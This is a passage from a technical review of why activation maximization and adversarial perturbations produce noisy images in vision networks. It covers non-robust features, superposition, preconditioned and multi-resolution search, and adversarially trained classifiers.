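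In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered photos that were all mislabeled, and it still generalized to the original test set. He sees the Ilyas experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the parallel. If a mediocre network labels green pictures "frog", a new network trained on its mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real photos. This supports their claim that the errors contain real information, but it weakens the claim that the information has to be invisible, because people can see a green background.

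The definitions also let a feature count as useful and non-robust when only its useless part is fragile. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed such a feature by adding a fragile, useless part to a visible, useful one. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their theory allows such features but argue that the experiment rules them out. They reason that an attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-target set would learn the useful part with the wrong label and do poorly on the test set.

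People may also be able to recognize these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and reports that they did well above chance for most of the images.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is closer to activation maximization because it did not limit how far the pixels could change. They started from a randomly chosen photo and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer were close to those for a different photo, such as one of a horse. With a standard network, the resulting images tended to look like the starting photos. They gave each image the label of the photo whose activations it matched, and a new network trained on these images was accurate on ordinary photos but had almost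 no resistance to attacks. An image that does not look like a horse can therefore produce a standard network's response to one and still help another network learn to recognize horses.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every adversarial example carries such patterns. Besides the network f under attack, he trained ten more ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, and his attack minimized

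L(f, x, target class) + average over the ten of L(f_i, x, true class)

where L is the network's error on the given label. The attack has to fool f while leaving the other ten networks right, which discourages any change that networks in general associate with the target class.

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment, with the next class in the list as the target. In the table, "fools a new network" refers to a ResNet18 that was not used to make the attack. The last two columns show the accuracy of a network trained on the relabeled photos, measured first against the true class and then against the next class in the list, which is how photos with the same visible content were labeled in its training set.

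| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy, true class | Accuracy, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fool f almost every time, but they fool hardly any other network, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about real photos. He describes the gradient as the sum of a component along the data manifold, which contains features of the target class, and a random component that points off the manifold. If someone attacks a photo of a dog to make a network classify it as a plane, the manifold component might make the photo bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Ordinary attacks follow both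 components, and so does activation maximization, so if this account is right, its images should mix class information with random patterns.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 at every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin had shown the same effect with corrupted training images, but only in linear classifiers.

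Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs won't remove its adversarial examples. They also found that Nakkiran's result fits a trend in their data. They had trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with the ResNet-50, and the ones that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples are low on both measures.

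Part of their reply is that networks trained on the fixed-target set follow the hidden patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran's results for ordinary attacks support this under the L2 budget (33.2% against 27.3%) but not under the L∞ budget (23.7% against 40.4%).

### Superposition

In the debate over Ilyas's results, "feature" mostly means a pattern in the pixels. Another explanation concerns how a network stores features internally. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates others.

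Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features along the directions

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present in the image with strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃, the layer's activations are h = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃. A unit in the next layer that detects feature 1 computes

h · f₁ = s₁ + 0.5s₂ + 0.5s₃

then subtracts a threshold of 0.6 and outputs zero if the result is negative. When feature 2 is present alone at strength 1, the sum is 0.5 and the unit stays silent. When feature 1 is present alone, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs 0.4. The arrangement works as long as features 2 and 3 rarely appear together.

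But f₂ + f₃ = f₁, so an image that contains features 2 and 3 but not feature 1 produces the same activations as feature 1 alone, and later layers cannot distinguish the two. Once the unit is active, adding 0.1 to both s₂ and s₃ raises its activation by 0.1, just as adding 0.1 to s₁ would. Activation maximization could therefore raise the unit's activation by any amount without drawing the feature the unit is there to detect.

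In larger layers the other features can dominate. In a layer with 5,120 features in 512 dimensions, the squared overlaps between one feature's direction and all 5,120 directions, including its own, sum to at least 5,120/512 = 10 on average, however the directions are arranged. The feature's overlap with itself contributes only 1. So when the gradient is expressed in feature strengths, at least 90% of its squared length belongs, on average, to features other than the intended one. Each of them accounts for only a small share, because the typical overlap is about 0.04. In practice, thresholds cancel some of this, and a search over pixels cannot adjust each feature separately.

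Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use this mechanism to explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. An attack changes many features whose only connection is that their directions overlap with the target's. This explains why the image is unreadable better than it explains why the image is fine-grained. Thousands of faint, smooth patterns would add up to smooth blotches, so the features themselves must contain fine detail for the sum to look like static.

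Their strongest evidence comes from toy models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 of these, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of the time. When features were rarer, the models packed more of them into the hidden units, which is called superposition, and an attack with a budget of 10% of the input's average length did more damage to the reconstruction. Vulnerability dipped only where the models stored features in opposite pairs along the same axis. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the pair of models they compared, the standard one had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one. In toy models, then, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

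For image networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They used ImageNet ResNet18s trained without attacks or against L2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. (The layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.) Since nobody can count a real network's features directly, they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations and measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed them. With the same number of active features, the reconstructions were better for more robust networks, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but activations that vary mainly along a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap.

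They also counted how many autoencoder features were active in the last group of layers. Ordinary photos activated 126 on average, and photos altered by a one-step attack activated 128. Photos altered by a multi-step attack, which recomputes the gradient at each step as activation maximization does, activated 351.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the perturbation itself. In their toy task, the input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers, fewer than the number of classes, and then computes a score for each class. If W is the compression matrix and w_c is the direction that the network reads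 for class c, the change that best raises class t over class s is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, this changes the evidence for any class i other than s and t in proportion to w_i · (w_t − w_s). That change would be zero if all the class directions were at right angles to each other.

Ordinary gradient attacks found almost the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

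The arrangement of directions also determined whether attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, networks trained from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. On this account, perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar data overlap their features in similar ways.

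For the image tests, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on four small-image datasets, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the perturbation changed each class score and compared these changes with the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because their scores would match automatically. For example, an attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship.

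| Width of the inserted layer, CIFAR-10 | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best for networks that the researchers compressed so much that they classified badly, and it explains little once there is a dimension for each class. But an ImageNet ResNet-18 has to fit 1,000 classes into 512 dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In transformers without the inserted layer, increasing the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay therefore has opposite effects on the noise. It shrinks the random weights left over from training, as Melamed and colleagues' theory predicts, but strong weight decay also crowds the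 classes together.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Their image experiments cover only the last layer, so they show which class scores an attack changes but don't explain why its pixels look like static.

### Small dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial examples arise partly because small dense mixtures build up in the weights of hidden units during ordinary training. Adversarial training removes these mixtures, a process they call feature purification. They proved that a network with rectified linear units is vulnerable to perturbations of a certain size after ordinary training, but resists every perturbation of that size after adversarial training with even a simple gradient attack.

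To see why a mixture would spoil activation maximization, suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on the pattern it is meant to detect and 0.03 on each of 1,000 others, where all the patterns have length one and are at right angles to each other. A photo that contains ten of the others at full strength, some positive and some negative, shifts the unit's activation by only about 0.09, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove the small weights. But together those weights account for 47% of the gradient's squared length (0.9 of 1.9). An image that contains each of the 1,000 patterns at 3% strength raises the activation by 0.9, nearly as much as the intended pattern at full strength, and a person could not pick out any of them.

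Unlike the leftover weights in Melamed and colleagues' theory, these mixtures come from training, so a network with tiny starting weights could still develop them.

### Whether the sensitivity is confined to high frequencies

If the noise reflected only the architecture, its frequencies should stay the same when the training data change. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient. The transform preserves length, so the powers at all frequencies add up to the gradient's total power, and the power at one frequency determines how much a wave of that frequency can change the output. The networks were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the dataset and the training method as well as the architecture.

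Fine detail in photos contains class information. In another reply to Ilyas, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained models on only the high-frequency part of images, and the models learned to classify from it. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another case of networks learning from data that looks meaningless to people.

The clearest evidence that learning matters comes from networks with the same architecture but different training. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet photos while making it imitate a second network trained on event-camera versions of the same pictures. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they capture outlines better than surface texture. Compared with a ResNet-34 trained on photos alone, the new network resisted high-frequency noise better and was more accurate under attacks that changed each value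 by up to 1/255. It was less accurate on ordinary photos, at 69.7% compared with 73.9%.

The strided layers were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. But the network was still vulnerable to noise in the frequency bands it now relied on, and to distortions that break up edges, such as heavy pixelation. A network seems to be sensitive to whatever it has learned to use, which in ordinary ImageNet training includes a good deal of fine texture. When Kihara and colleagues trained a network only to imitate the event-camera one, its first-layer filters also became smooth, whereas those of the ordinary network contained noisy high-frequency patterns. The imitating network was only 53.5% accurate.

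### What an unconstrained search should show

If the noise is an accident of one network, it should not affect other networks, and a network trained on such images, labeled with the maximized class, should learn nothing about photos. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images only partly fit the first prediction, since two copies of AlexNet often gave an image the same label but seldom both did so with high confidence.

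If the static consists of non-robust features, it should activate other networks trained on similar photos, and a new network trained on it should be able to classify real photos. Its texture should also change with the training data. The relabeling experiments support this for small changes to a photo. The activation-matching experiment supports it when the size of the change isn't limited, although that experiment started from photos, not noise. Nakkiran's result suggests that the search will also pick up quirks of the individual network, because the update rule doesn't distinguish them from features.

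Superposition predicts that the search will activate many features unrelated to the target, in combinations that photos never produce. Consistent with this, Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images bypass the usual intermediate activations, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski got jumbled animal parts from one channel. Superposition also predicts cleaner images when the target is a sparse autoencoder feature, which should have less overlap than a raw channel. But without a helpful starting image, Szokalski and Modrzejewski's searches on autoencoder features collapsed into noise too. Overlap in earlier layers could explain this, since the autoencoder separates features at only one layer.

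Under feature purification, the image should contain the intended pattern beneath a faint mixture of everything else. A longer search should strengthen the pattern without removing the mixture, which is roughly what Olah and colleagues saw on GoogLeNet.

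## What happens when only the search changes

Explanations based on strided layers, leftover weights, non-robust features and superposition all place the cause of the noise in the network. A researcher can test how far this is true by keeping the weights fixed and changing only how the search moves through pixel space. If the noise then disappears, the weights cannot be the whole cause.

### Different step sizes for different frequencies

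Suppose the search adjusts a second list of numbers, z, and a fixed matrix S turns z into the image:

x = Sz

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Sᵀ∇a(x), so one step of gradient ascent is

z ← z + ηSᵀ∇a(x)

Multiplying both sides by S shows what the step does to the image:

x ← x + ηSSᵀ∇a(x)

The only difference from plain activation maximization is the factor SSᵀ. If z holds the strengths of the image's waves, and S multiplies each wave of frequency f by s(f) before summing them, then SSᵀ multiplies the step at frequency f by s(f)². Rescaling the step this way is called preconditioning.

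In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that photos have equal power at every frequency. Since the power of photos falls as 1/f², that means s(f) = 1/f. The step for a one-cycle wave stays the same, and the step for a 112-cycle wave shrinks by a factor of 12,544. Over 2,560 steps, the number they used, the finest wave would move about as far as plain gradient ascent moves it in a fifth of one step. (They used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each value separately, so their slowdown was closer to a factor of 112.)

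As long as no s(f) is zero, every image corresponds to exactly one z, and the gradient in z is zero exactly where the gradient in x is zero. The maxima are therefore the same, but the search may end at a different one. Take a unit whose activation depends on the strength p of a coarse wave and the strength q of a fine one:

a = p² + q² − ½(p⁴ + q⁴) − 2p²q²

The formula has one maximum at p = 1, q = 0 and another at p = 0, q = 1, both with an activation of ½. Flipping the sign of p or q doesn't change the activation. From p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, plain gradient ascent ends at the fine wave, because q has a head start and the formula treats p and q alike. If s is 1 for the coarse wave and ½ for the fine one, q grows a quarter as fast as before, p overtakes it, and the search ends at the coarse wave. A search that starts from static gives fine waves a similar head start.

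Blurring the gradient is also preconditioning, but blurring the image after each step is not. If the blur multiplies wave f by b(f), the image stops changing when b(f)(x_f + ηg_f) = x_f, where x_f and g_f are the strengths of that wave in the image and the gradient, and η is the step size. At that point g_f = x_f(1 − b(f))/(ηb(f)), which is not zero for any wave in the image that the blur weakens. The search therefore stops away from the activation's maxima, as it would with a penalty on fine waves.

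Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their preconditioner led to different maxima or only reached the same ones faster. With all other priors switched off, it still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests different maxima. But their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so none had converged, and the patterns may have needed more steps to appear.

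In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that preconditioning is not enough on some newer networks. They used it to maximize each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class scores. On average, the resulting images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photos, which they did not see with LeNet or VGG. Preconditioning slows the growth of high frequencies, but they keep growing as long as the gradient pushes them the same way, and the researchers suspect that in deeper networks they eventually build up anyway. The checkerboard account does not predict this difference, since VGG downsamples five times and a standard vision transformer only once.

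Fel and colleagues instead fixed the strength of every wave at its average over ImageNet photos and let the search change only the waves' positions. This produced recognizable images on large transformers, with random crops and added noise as the only other aids. Unlike preconditioning, this method rules out every image with a different spectrum, so it changes the maxima as well as the path the search takes.

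### Moving the image between steps

A grid caused by the strides always falls on the same pixels. If the search shifts the image by a random number of pixels before computing each gradient, then shifts the gradient back, the grid's position varies between steps. With a stride of 2, an odd shift swaps the pixels that get larger gradients with those that get smaller ones, so the grid averages out over many steps.

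In *Walrus*, McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. Walrus is a transformer that predicts how fluids and similar physical systems evolve. It compresses each frame with strided convolutions, rebuilds it with transposed convolutions, and uses each prediction as input for the next. A faint grid therefore builds up over a long forecast, much as it does over the steps of gradient ascent.

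Take a row of N values with spectrum û, and a stride of P that reduces it to M = N/P values. Let ĝ and ĥ be the factors by which the two convolutions multiply each frequency. Without nonlinearities, the rebuilt row at frequency k is

v̂[k] = ĥ[k]ĝ[k]û[k] + Σ_j ĥ[k]ĝ[k+jM]û[k+jM], with j from 1 to P − 1

The first term is what a layer without a stride would give, up to a constant. The other terms are the aliases of wave k. Shifting the row by s pixels multiplies wave k by exp(−2πisk/N). Undoing the shift cancels that factor in the first term but leaves alias j with a factor of exp(−2πisj/P). That factor averages to zero over all shifts, so only the first term remains.

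In a classifier, the forward and backward passes through a strided layer perform the same two operations. If the unit's activation is half the sum of the layer's squared outputs, the formula gives its input gradient exactly, with ĥ matched to ĝ. The average gradient under random shifts is then the gradient of a layer without a stride. In a full network, nonlinearities and image borders make the cancellation inexact. The averaged backward pass of Herdt and colleagues applies the same idea, averaging over four fixed shifts inside the network.

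Applying one random shift per prediction cut Walrus's median long-run error by 54% and reduced the number of datasets on which its forecasts became unstable from 10 of 19 to 3. These figures show only that the cancellation helps in a real network, because McCabe and colleagues did not study activation maximization.

Random shifts can also help find the source of a texture, provided the unit being maximized is a whole channel. In a network with no downsampling, shifting the image shifts the channel's responses with it, so their sum changes only because of effects at the borders. Any texture that shifts remove from a channel's image must therefore come from the downsampling layers or the borders.

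For a single neuron, or a classifier that reads fixed positions, random shifts remove more than the grid. Moving a 112-cycle wave by one pixel flips its sign, so averaging over shifts of 0 and 1 cancels that wave in the gradient of any linear unit. Random shifts would also remove the static from Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, which have no strides.

Shifts do not always remove the grid in practice. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, visualized small networks that control simulated robot arms from camera images. They combined random shifts with random rescaling and blurring, but high-frequency patterns remained, which they attributed to strided convolutions. However, their searches ran for only 20 steps. A grid whose sign flips at random for 20 steps typically reaches 1/√20, or about 22%, of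 the strength it would reach without shifts, so the theory predicts some leftover grid.

### Coarse waves first

Bladon and Bent changed the order in which the search could use different frequencies. Using TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity, they ran two searches for the face region's preferred image. One ran at 256 × 256 pixels throughout, and the other started at 64 × 64, moved to 128 × 128 and finished at 256 × 256. Both could have ended at the same images. The selectivity ratio, which is the predicted response of the face region divided by the average response of the other regions, was 3.59 for the first search and 13.33 for the second. Bladon and Bent explain that the second search settles on an overall layout before it can use fine waves.

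The ratio measures noise only indirectly, because it also rises when the other regions respond less. The comparison covers one brain region, and the study ran five restarts per region and no significance tests. In greyscale, the three-stage search was not clearly better than one that stayed at 64 × 64.

Restricting the search to greyscale prevented the fine texture that appeared in the colour search. The colour search could have reached any grey image, but it ended at a textured one whose predicted response was barely higher than that of the greyscale result. So the texture is easy for the search to reach but adds almost nothing to the predicted response.

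### Many resolutions at once

The strongest evidence that the search matters comes from CLIP, whose ordinary encoders gave uninterpretable images under plain activation maximization. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognizable pictures from standard CLIP models by writing the image as a sum of components at many resolutions:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

Each component P_r is an r × r picture, with r running from 1 to 224. The resize step enlarges each component to 224 × 224, and the tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components at once to increase the similarity between the image and a caption.

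This is preconditioning in another form. A component of width r can hold waves of up to r/2 cycles, so nearly all components can hold a one-cycle wave, but only the largest can hold a 112-cycle wave. Each value in a small component also controls many pixels. If there is a component at every width and resizing is exact, the step for frequency f is multiplied by the sum of (224/r)² over all widths r from 2f to 224. This multiplier is about 32,000 for one cycle and 1 for 112 cycles. The largest component can represent any image by itself, so the method does not rule out any valid image.

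Fort and Whitaker ran 100 steps of plain gradient ascent. At each step they averaged the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 altered copies of the image, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The results included volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags, and a generated image had a spectrum close to 1/f². They also compared three versions of the search:

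| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixels directly | adversarial pattern |
| Pixels, with altered copies and three models | some structure, not coherent |
| Many resolutions, with altered copies and three models | recognizable picture |

The comparison shows only one picture per version and has no measure of recognizability, but it does show that these networks respond strongly to recognizable images that the plain search misses. Fort and Whitaker also say that one model is enough and that using three improves the images only marginally, so averaging away the quirks of individual networks cannot be the main reason the method works. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and they have no theory of why the method works so well.

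The shifts and the noise change the maxima, unlike the multiple resolutions, because the image must still score well after random alterations. Since the altered copies were crucial to the results, the experiment does not show whether the results came from a better search or a different objective.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text. They took the direction that a word such as "Jupiter" produces in a given layer and searched for an image whose activations point the same way. Then they asked GPT-5 what the image showed. For images from the first layer, GPT-5 named more than half of the animals correctly when told that the image showed an animal. It also named 70% of the seasons correctly, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

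In layers 15 and 20, almost none of the images were recognizable. Wybitul and colleagues had separately compared the directions for "apple" and "orange" with photos of the fruits and with white noise. From about layer 15 to layer 22, both directions matched white noise better than they matched any of the photos. Changing the search can't help much there, because noise scores higher than a photo on the quantity the search maximizes. In a second model, InternVL 3, the directions matched the right fruit in the middle layers too, and the search for animals worked there. So in these two models, the constrained search failed in the layers where the directions matched noise better than photos.

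### Searching in a compressed image space

Another option is to optimize the compressed image instead of its pixels, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski did with Stable Diffusion. One of their reasons was that the decoder, which turns a compressed image into pixels, contains many convolutional blocks that would add their own checkerboards to the gradient. But working in the compressed space produced other artifacts, because its values normally lie between −3 and 3 and the decoder turns values outside that range into oversaturated, overexposed pictures. To counter this, they penalized values outside the range and any unusual mean or spread.

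The high-frequency noise did not go away either, since every search without a helpful starting image collapsed. On early layers, though, a simple version of the search gave clear images without the full set of priors. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute this to the gradient's shorter path, but early layers also detect simpler patterns, so the path length may not be the only reason.

Each starting image came from strengthening the target feature while Stable Diffusion generated a picture. One channel's starting image contained a house-like shape, but the same shape appeared for unrelated channels that used the same random seed, so the channel had not produced it. In another case, the final image mostly resembled the starting one. The evidence is more convincing for a feature that responds to diagonal compositions, because the optimized images had clear diagonal strokes and the starting images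 did not.

### Separating the unit from the constraint

A recognizable image may look as it does because of the constraint, not the unit. The problem is worst with a learned prior, such as an image generator trained on photos, because it can produce a realistic face even when the unit responds only to an oval. Simpler constraints add less, but they still affect the image. If the search had to use a natural spectrum, that spectrum is no evidence about the unit. A single object in the middle of the picture is weak evidence in Gemma, because Wybitul and colleagues gave more weight to the centre of the image.

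Keeping the search settings the same and changing only the target is one way to isolate the unit's contribution. Bladon and Bent did this for seven brain regions and got small oriented edges for the first visual area, streaks for a motion area, and eyes and noses for the face area. These differences must come from the model they were searching, though the limit on fine waves could still have hidden detail in all seven images.

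A constraint can also remove something the network does respond to. CLIP recognizes written words, and Fort and Whitaker had to add a negatively weighted caption, "Optical Character Recognition", to stop the search from spelling out its target. Many of the Gemma images also contained text. A search that suppresses fine patterns could likewise remove non-robust features.

Failures are hard to interpret too. Wybitul and colleagues point out that an unrecognizable result may mean only that the search failed or that the constraints were too strict. GPT-5 also recognized many images that people would not easily recognize, so the success rate depends on whether a person or a model judges the images.

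## Gradient ascent on adversarially trained models

Fort and Whitaker got recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models by changing the search. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups instead kept plain gradient ascent on the pixels and applied it to networks trained against adversarial examples. This produced recognizable objects and textures with little or no help from a prior.

### Training as a min–max problem

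Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the network's average error as small as possible:

min_θ E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here L is the error on an image x with label y, and E is the average over the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could make within the budget ε:

min_θ E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

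The trainer approximates the worst δ with projected gradient ascent, the usual attack that pulls δ back inside the budget after every gradient step. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet. Their L2 budget of 3.0 allows a typical change of about two brightness levels per value. One training step goes as follows:

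1. Take a batch of photos and add a small random change δ to each, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, rescale it to a length of 0.5 and add it to δ. If δ is now longer than 3.0, shrink it to 3.0.
3. Repeat the previous step until δ has had seven gradient updates.
4. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of L(x + δ, y; θ) with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small distance against it.

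The weights change at every step, so the trainer has to find new perturbations for every batch. An adversarial training step needs eight forward and eight backward passes through the network, while an ordinary step needs one of each.

The loop over δ is an ordinary adversarial attack, and the objective constrains the network only on images within ε of a training photo. Activation maximization moves much farther than ε and often starts from noise, so the objective alone does not guarantee better results on an adversarially trained network.

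### Gradients that line up with the photo

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, some normally and some adversarially. They then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of several images, with no processing beyond scaling the values and clipping extreme ones for display. The normally trained networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice in the image. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

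They also followed the gradient a long way. Each search started from a test photo and raised the error on its correct label, usually with a much larger budget than the one used in training:

| Dataset | L2 budget, training | L2 budget, search | L∞ budget, training | L∞ budget, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

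Gradient ascent on a standard network produced a noisy version of the starting photo. On a robust network, the result often looked like an image of another class. Blending the starting photo with the final image in varying proportions gave a plausible, gradual change from one class to the other.

The evidence consists of example images, and Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient experiments exploratory. The searches also started from photos, which already have natural edges and shading, so they do not show whether gradient ascent on a robust network can produce a natural-looking image from random noise.

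### Single units

Engstrom and colleagues applied the plain search to individual units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, whose activations they call the representation R(x). They ran 200 steps of gradient ascent on one entry of R(x) at a time, starting from images that included photos, noise and plain grey. Their settings include an L2 limit of 1,000, which has no effect because two images with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 can be at most 388 apart. If each step had a length of 1, the search could move an image 67 times as far as the training budget.

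In the robust network, maximizing each unit produced an easily recognizable feature, and the same feature appeared from different starting images. For two randomly chosen units, the test photos that activated each unit most strongly also contained its feature, so the feature was not an artifact of the search.

In a standard ResNet-50, the search easily found images that strongly activated a unit, but they were meaningless to people. They often resembled the starting image, and those that had changed more contained abstract patterns. A standard VGG16 also gave far less readable images than the robust network. Adding random shifts and rotations to the search on VGG16 helped, but the images were still clearly worse than those from the robust network with no prior.

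Engstrom and colleagues then tried to match the whole representation of a target photo x₂, starting from an unrelated image x₁:

minimize ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ over δ

With a standard network, the final image still looks like the starting image, as in the activation-matching experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, but with the robust network it resembles the target. The robust network produced this resemblance when the search started from Gaussian noise, and for target photos from classes not in its training data.

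Local robustness alone would produce a weaker effect. If a network barely reacts to changes smaller than 3.0, the search cannot match another photo's representation within that distance, but it could still find a match a little farther out. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move, the search found a close match on the robust network only once the limit was far larger than the training budget, while on the standard network it found one close to the starting photo.

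### Whole classes

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same approach to generate pictures of a chosen class. Using a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3, they took 60 steps to raise the log-probability of the class, staying within an L2 distance of 40 from the starting image. The same kind of search could also fill in a deleted patch of a photo, turn a horse into a zebra, or turn a hand-drawn sketch into a realistic animal.

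Image quality was measured with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and assigns many different labels across the set. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for images from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photos. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's images scored 7.5 and BigGAN's scored 9.22.

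The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photos, reversed the ImageNet ranking. The robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4, and lower values are better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the classifier behind the Inception Score is likely to label them with high confidence. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the images look real.

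Their starting images also contributed to the results by imposing a weak prior before the first gradient step. Each was a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as photos of the class, which gave it typical colours and coarse layout. They fitted this distribution to photos shrunk by a factor of four and then enlarged the draws, so the starting images contained no independent noise from pixel to pixel.

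Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) avoided this problem in *Backward Feature Correction* by training the network adversarially. They started from a random 32 × 32 image and took 2,000 gradient steps to maximize one neuron of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. With normal training, the result looked like high-frequency noise. For adversarial training, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 to two copies of each photo, then took four attack steps within an L2 radius of 0.5. The same search on the adversarially trained network gave readable features that became more complex from layer to layer.

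Their search was constrained only by a mild weight decay of 0.003 on the image, which acts like Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on extreme pixel values. If the decay shrinks the image by 0.3% at every step, only about 0.25% of the starting image's strength remains after 2,000 steps. Nearly all of the noise from the normally trained network must then have come from its gradients, not the random start.

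The ResNet-34 has the same strided layers after either kind of training. This supports the conclusion from Herdt and colleagues' measurements that strides alone do not make an image unreadable.

### Other ways to make a network robust

Adversarial training might not be the only kind of training that has this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which turns a network f into a new classifier by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input:

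f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ]

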